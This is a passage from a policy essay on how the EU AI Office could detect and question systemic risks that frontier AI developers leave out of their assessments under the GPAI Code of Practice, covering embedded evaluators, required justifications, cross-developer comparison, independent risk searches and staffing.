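The Code's rules on access after release also cover only identified risks. Developers must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. They can't retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. These are strong protections, but a researcher who suspects a different danger may be able to study only the public version.

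Evaluators who work inside a company could see more of how it chose its risks than a Model Report is likely to contain. Martino Lena (2026) reports in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier laboratories, and that Anthropic has committed to embedded outside evaluators. An evaluator who attended the meeting where staff compiled the list of risks could see which candidate risks they dropped, how long they discussed each one and whether a launch date affected the decision.

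Embedded evaluators would require a lot of scarce expertise, and people who share an office with a safety team for months may come to share its assumptions. If the company invited them, it could also decide what they see. Martino Lena notes that Anthropic had withheld pre-release access to its Mythos 5.1 model from the UK's AI Security Institute only days before making its commitment. EU officials with a legal right of access would depend less on the company's goodwill.

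### Requiring reasons for each omission

The simplest reform would be to make developers explain why they left risks out. For each of the roughly 12 examples in Appendix 1.1, such as privacy or concentration of power, the developer would state whether it assessed the risk. If it didn't, it would say which part of the legal definition the risk failed to meet and what evidence it used. It would do the same for any other serious candidate risk it rejected.

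This would catch a developer that had never considered a well-known risk, or that had read one word of the definition as narrowly as possible. It would also expose reasoning that a developer applied to one risk but not another.

The explanations would take a modest amount of staff time. If each took two days, 12 would take 24 days, about as long as the Code suggests for testing a single risk. A more serious problem is that a developer's lawyers might make every explanation short and vague in case someone sues. Sending the reasons confidentially to the Office would reduce this problem but not remove it.

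If a developer had to explain only the candidate risks it had compiled, it would also have an incentive to compile fewer. A regulator can keep it from leaving out specific risks by asking about a fixed set of examples, but a risk that nobody has named would still go unmentioned.

The Office could introduce most of this reform now by asking every developer the same question in an Article 91 request. An amendment to the Code would be better in the long run, because developers would then record their reasons when they made the decision.

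### Comparing developers and naming their judgement calls

The Office is one of the few bodies that can compare many developers' Model Reports and ask why some assessed a risk that others left out. This takes only staff time, and officials don't need to know beforehand which risks matter.

Some differences will be justified, for example if no bank uses one of the models. Others will be differences in wording, as when one company writes about "emotional reliance" and another about "mental health". The comparison can't reveal a risk that every developer has left out.

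Martino Lena proposes a way to compare developers' reasoning as well as their results. The Office would maintain a public taxonomy of the points in a model's lifecycle where developers make judgements that science alone can't settle. Developers would explain what they decided at each point and which principles they applied, but would remain free to make their own decisions.

In one of the article's examples, OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on dangerous tasks and counted each refusal as a success, as though the model could have done the task. This is a cautious choice because it is more likely to overstate the danger than to miss it. Another company could count refusals as failures and report a score that makes its model look much safer, so readers need to know which method each company used.

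Martino Lena's examples concern testing and release, but the proposal would also suit risk identification. For example, the taxonomy could include a question about how developers treat harm that grows only because more people use a model. If two developers had the same figures on heavy chatbot use but gave different answers, the Office would see that they disagree about the law rather than the facts, and could issue guidance to settle the question for all developers.

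The article somewhat understates what information the Office can already get. It claims that nobody compels developers to disclose these choices as decisions, but Measure 10.1 lets the Office ask signatories for key decisions. The taxonomy would add a common structure and let developers know in advance what to record. But officials would have to keep it up to date, and developers would probably learn to give stock answers. The taxonomy could also leave out an important judgement, just as a list can leave out a risk.

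### Searching again, independently

The Office can learn little from reasons and comparisons about a risk that no developer has considered. An outside team would have to repeat the search independently to find such a risk. The Office could then ask about any severe risk that only that team listed.

Doing this for every model would take a lot of expert time. Suppose 15 developers each release two frontier models a year, and five experts spend two weeks on each model. That comes to 300 expert-weeks a year, or six to seven full-time experts. The experts would also need access to each company's confidential plans.

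A shared search would take much less work, because most frontier models have similar abilities and many of the same uses. Ten experts could each spend four weeks a year looking for risks that *any* such model might pose, for a total of 40 weeks of work. The Panel could organise the search and include people who rarely advise AI companies, such as child psychiatrists, employment lawyers and financial supervisors. If the Office published the results, every signatory would have to take them into account under Measure 2.1.

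The shared search would miss dangers specific to one model, such as those from an unusual new tool. The Office could reserve separate searches for models that differ a lot from their predecessors.

### Revising the list of prescribed risks

The chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting recommended that the Commission review the Code regularly, for example every two years, with emergency updates only in very rare cases. A review could add or remove prescribed risks.

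Adding omitted risks to the Code's prescribed list would catch omissions that persist after the Office has asked about them, since a developer can't justify leaving out a prescribed risk. But it would be slow. The first Code took nine months to draft, and each revision would reopen the disputes and lobbying over discrimination and fundamental rights. Developers could release several generations of models between reviews. In the meantime, the Office could publish guidance, which the chairs also recommended.

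In October 2026, the European Commission published detailed advice on one part of the Code. The report, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), covers who inside a company should be responsible for systemic risks and includes recommendations and a checklist. A similar report on risk identification could explain how to apply the phrase "specific to high-impact capabilities" and give worked examples of good and bad reasons for leaving a risk out.

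### Does the Office have enough people?

All these checks need staff who understand frontier models well enough to recognise a weak justification. The chairs wrote in July 2025 that the Office had hired excellent people but not enough of them. They wanted its AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff and the whole team implementing the Act to 200. They also urged the Commission to pay technical experts more and recruit them faster, as the UK's AI Security Institute had done.

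More recently, the think tank Pour Demain found the Office's projected staffing and budget inadequate and recommended that it have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

The chairs also raised a concern that bears directly on omitted risks. They said staff constantly faced urgent deadlines, so it was "nobody's job" to watch the frontier of AI development and consider what it meant for the Office's work. They proposed a separate foresight unit. The Office has since appointed a Lead Scientific Adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford, and gained the Panel's help. Both are useful, but an adviser and 60 experts with other jobs can't replace full-time staff whose main task is to look for new dangers.

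The Office has few staff, so it would do better to check some omissions thoroughly than all of them superficially. If a developer had left out 12 risks, officials could examine two at random. Each omission would then have a one-in-six chance of a thorough check. By the earlier calculation, that is only just enough to deter a developer that expects the maximum fine, and only if the check always succeeds. The Office should therefore also choose some cases deliberately, especially where a whistleblower has complained or other developers have reached the opposite conclusion.

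### Could close review create an unwritten list?

Suppose the Office asks every developer that left out harm to mental health to explain why. Even a developer that gives a good reason gets a second round of questions, while one that adds the risk to its list gets none. Within a year or two, every developer lists it. Assessing the risk has then become mandatory in practice, although nobody consulted the public, published the evidence or amended the Code.

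This is a serious objection to checking omissions closely. An unwritten list would have most of the disadvantages of a written one, including diverting work from the search for other dangers. It would also be harder for developers to challenge, because it wouldn't officially exist. Large companies in frequent contact with the Office would learn what it expects, but a new developer might find out only when it received a request. Different officials might also expect different things, as American bank examiners have done.

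The Office prefers private dialogue, which increases this danger. Its questions may be sensible, but other developers and the public can't see them or notice when a suggestion becomes a demand.

Never questioning an omission would be worse, since a developer could then leave out any risk it liked. The Office can reduce the danger by publishing the questions it asks everyone and anonymised examples of omissions it has accepted. The examples matter most, because developers won't believe they can leave out a risk for a good reason until they see that others have done so. Published guidance also has a recognised status under the Code, unlike a remark in a meeting.

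The Office should also accept a developer's decision to leave out a risk if the developer has compared its new model with the old one, found no increase in harm and shown its data, even if the Office would have preferred a longer list. If the Office presses every developer about the same risk year after year, it should propose adding that risk to the Code, where developers and their critics can argue about it openly.
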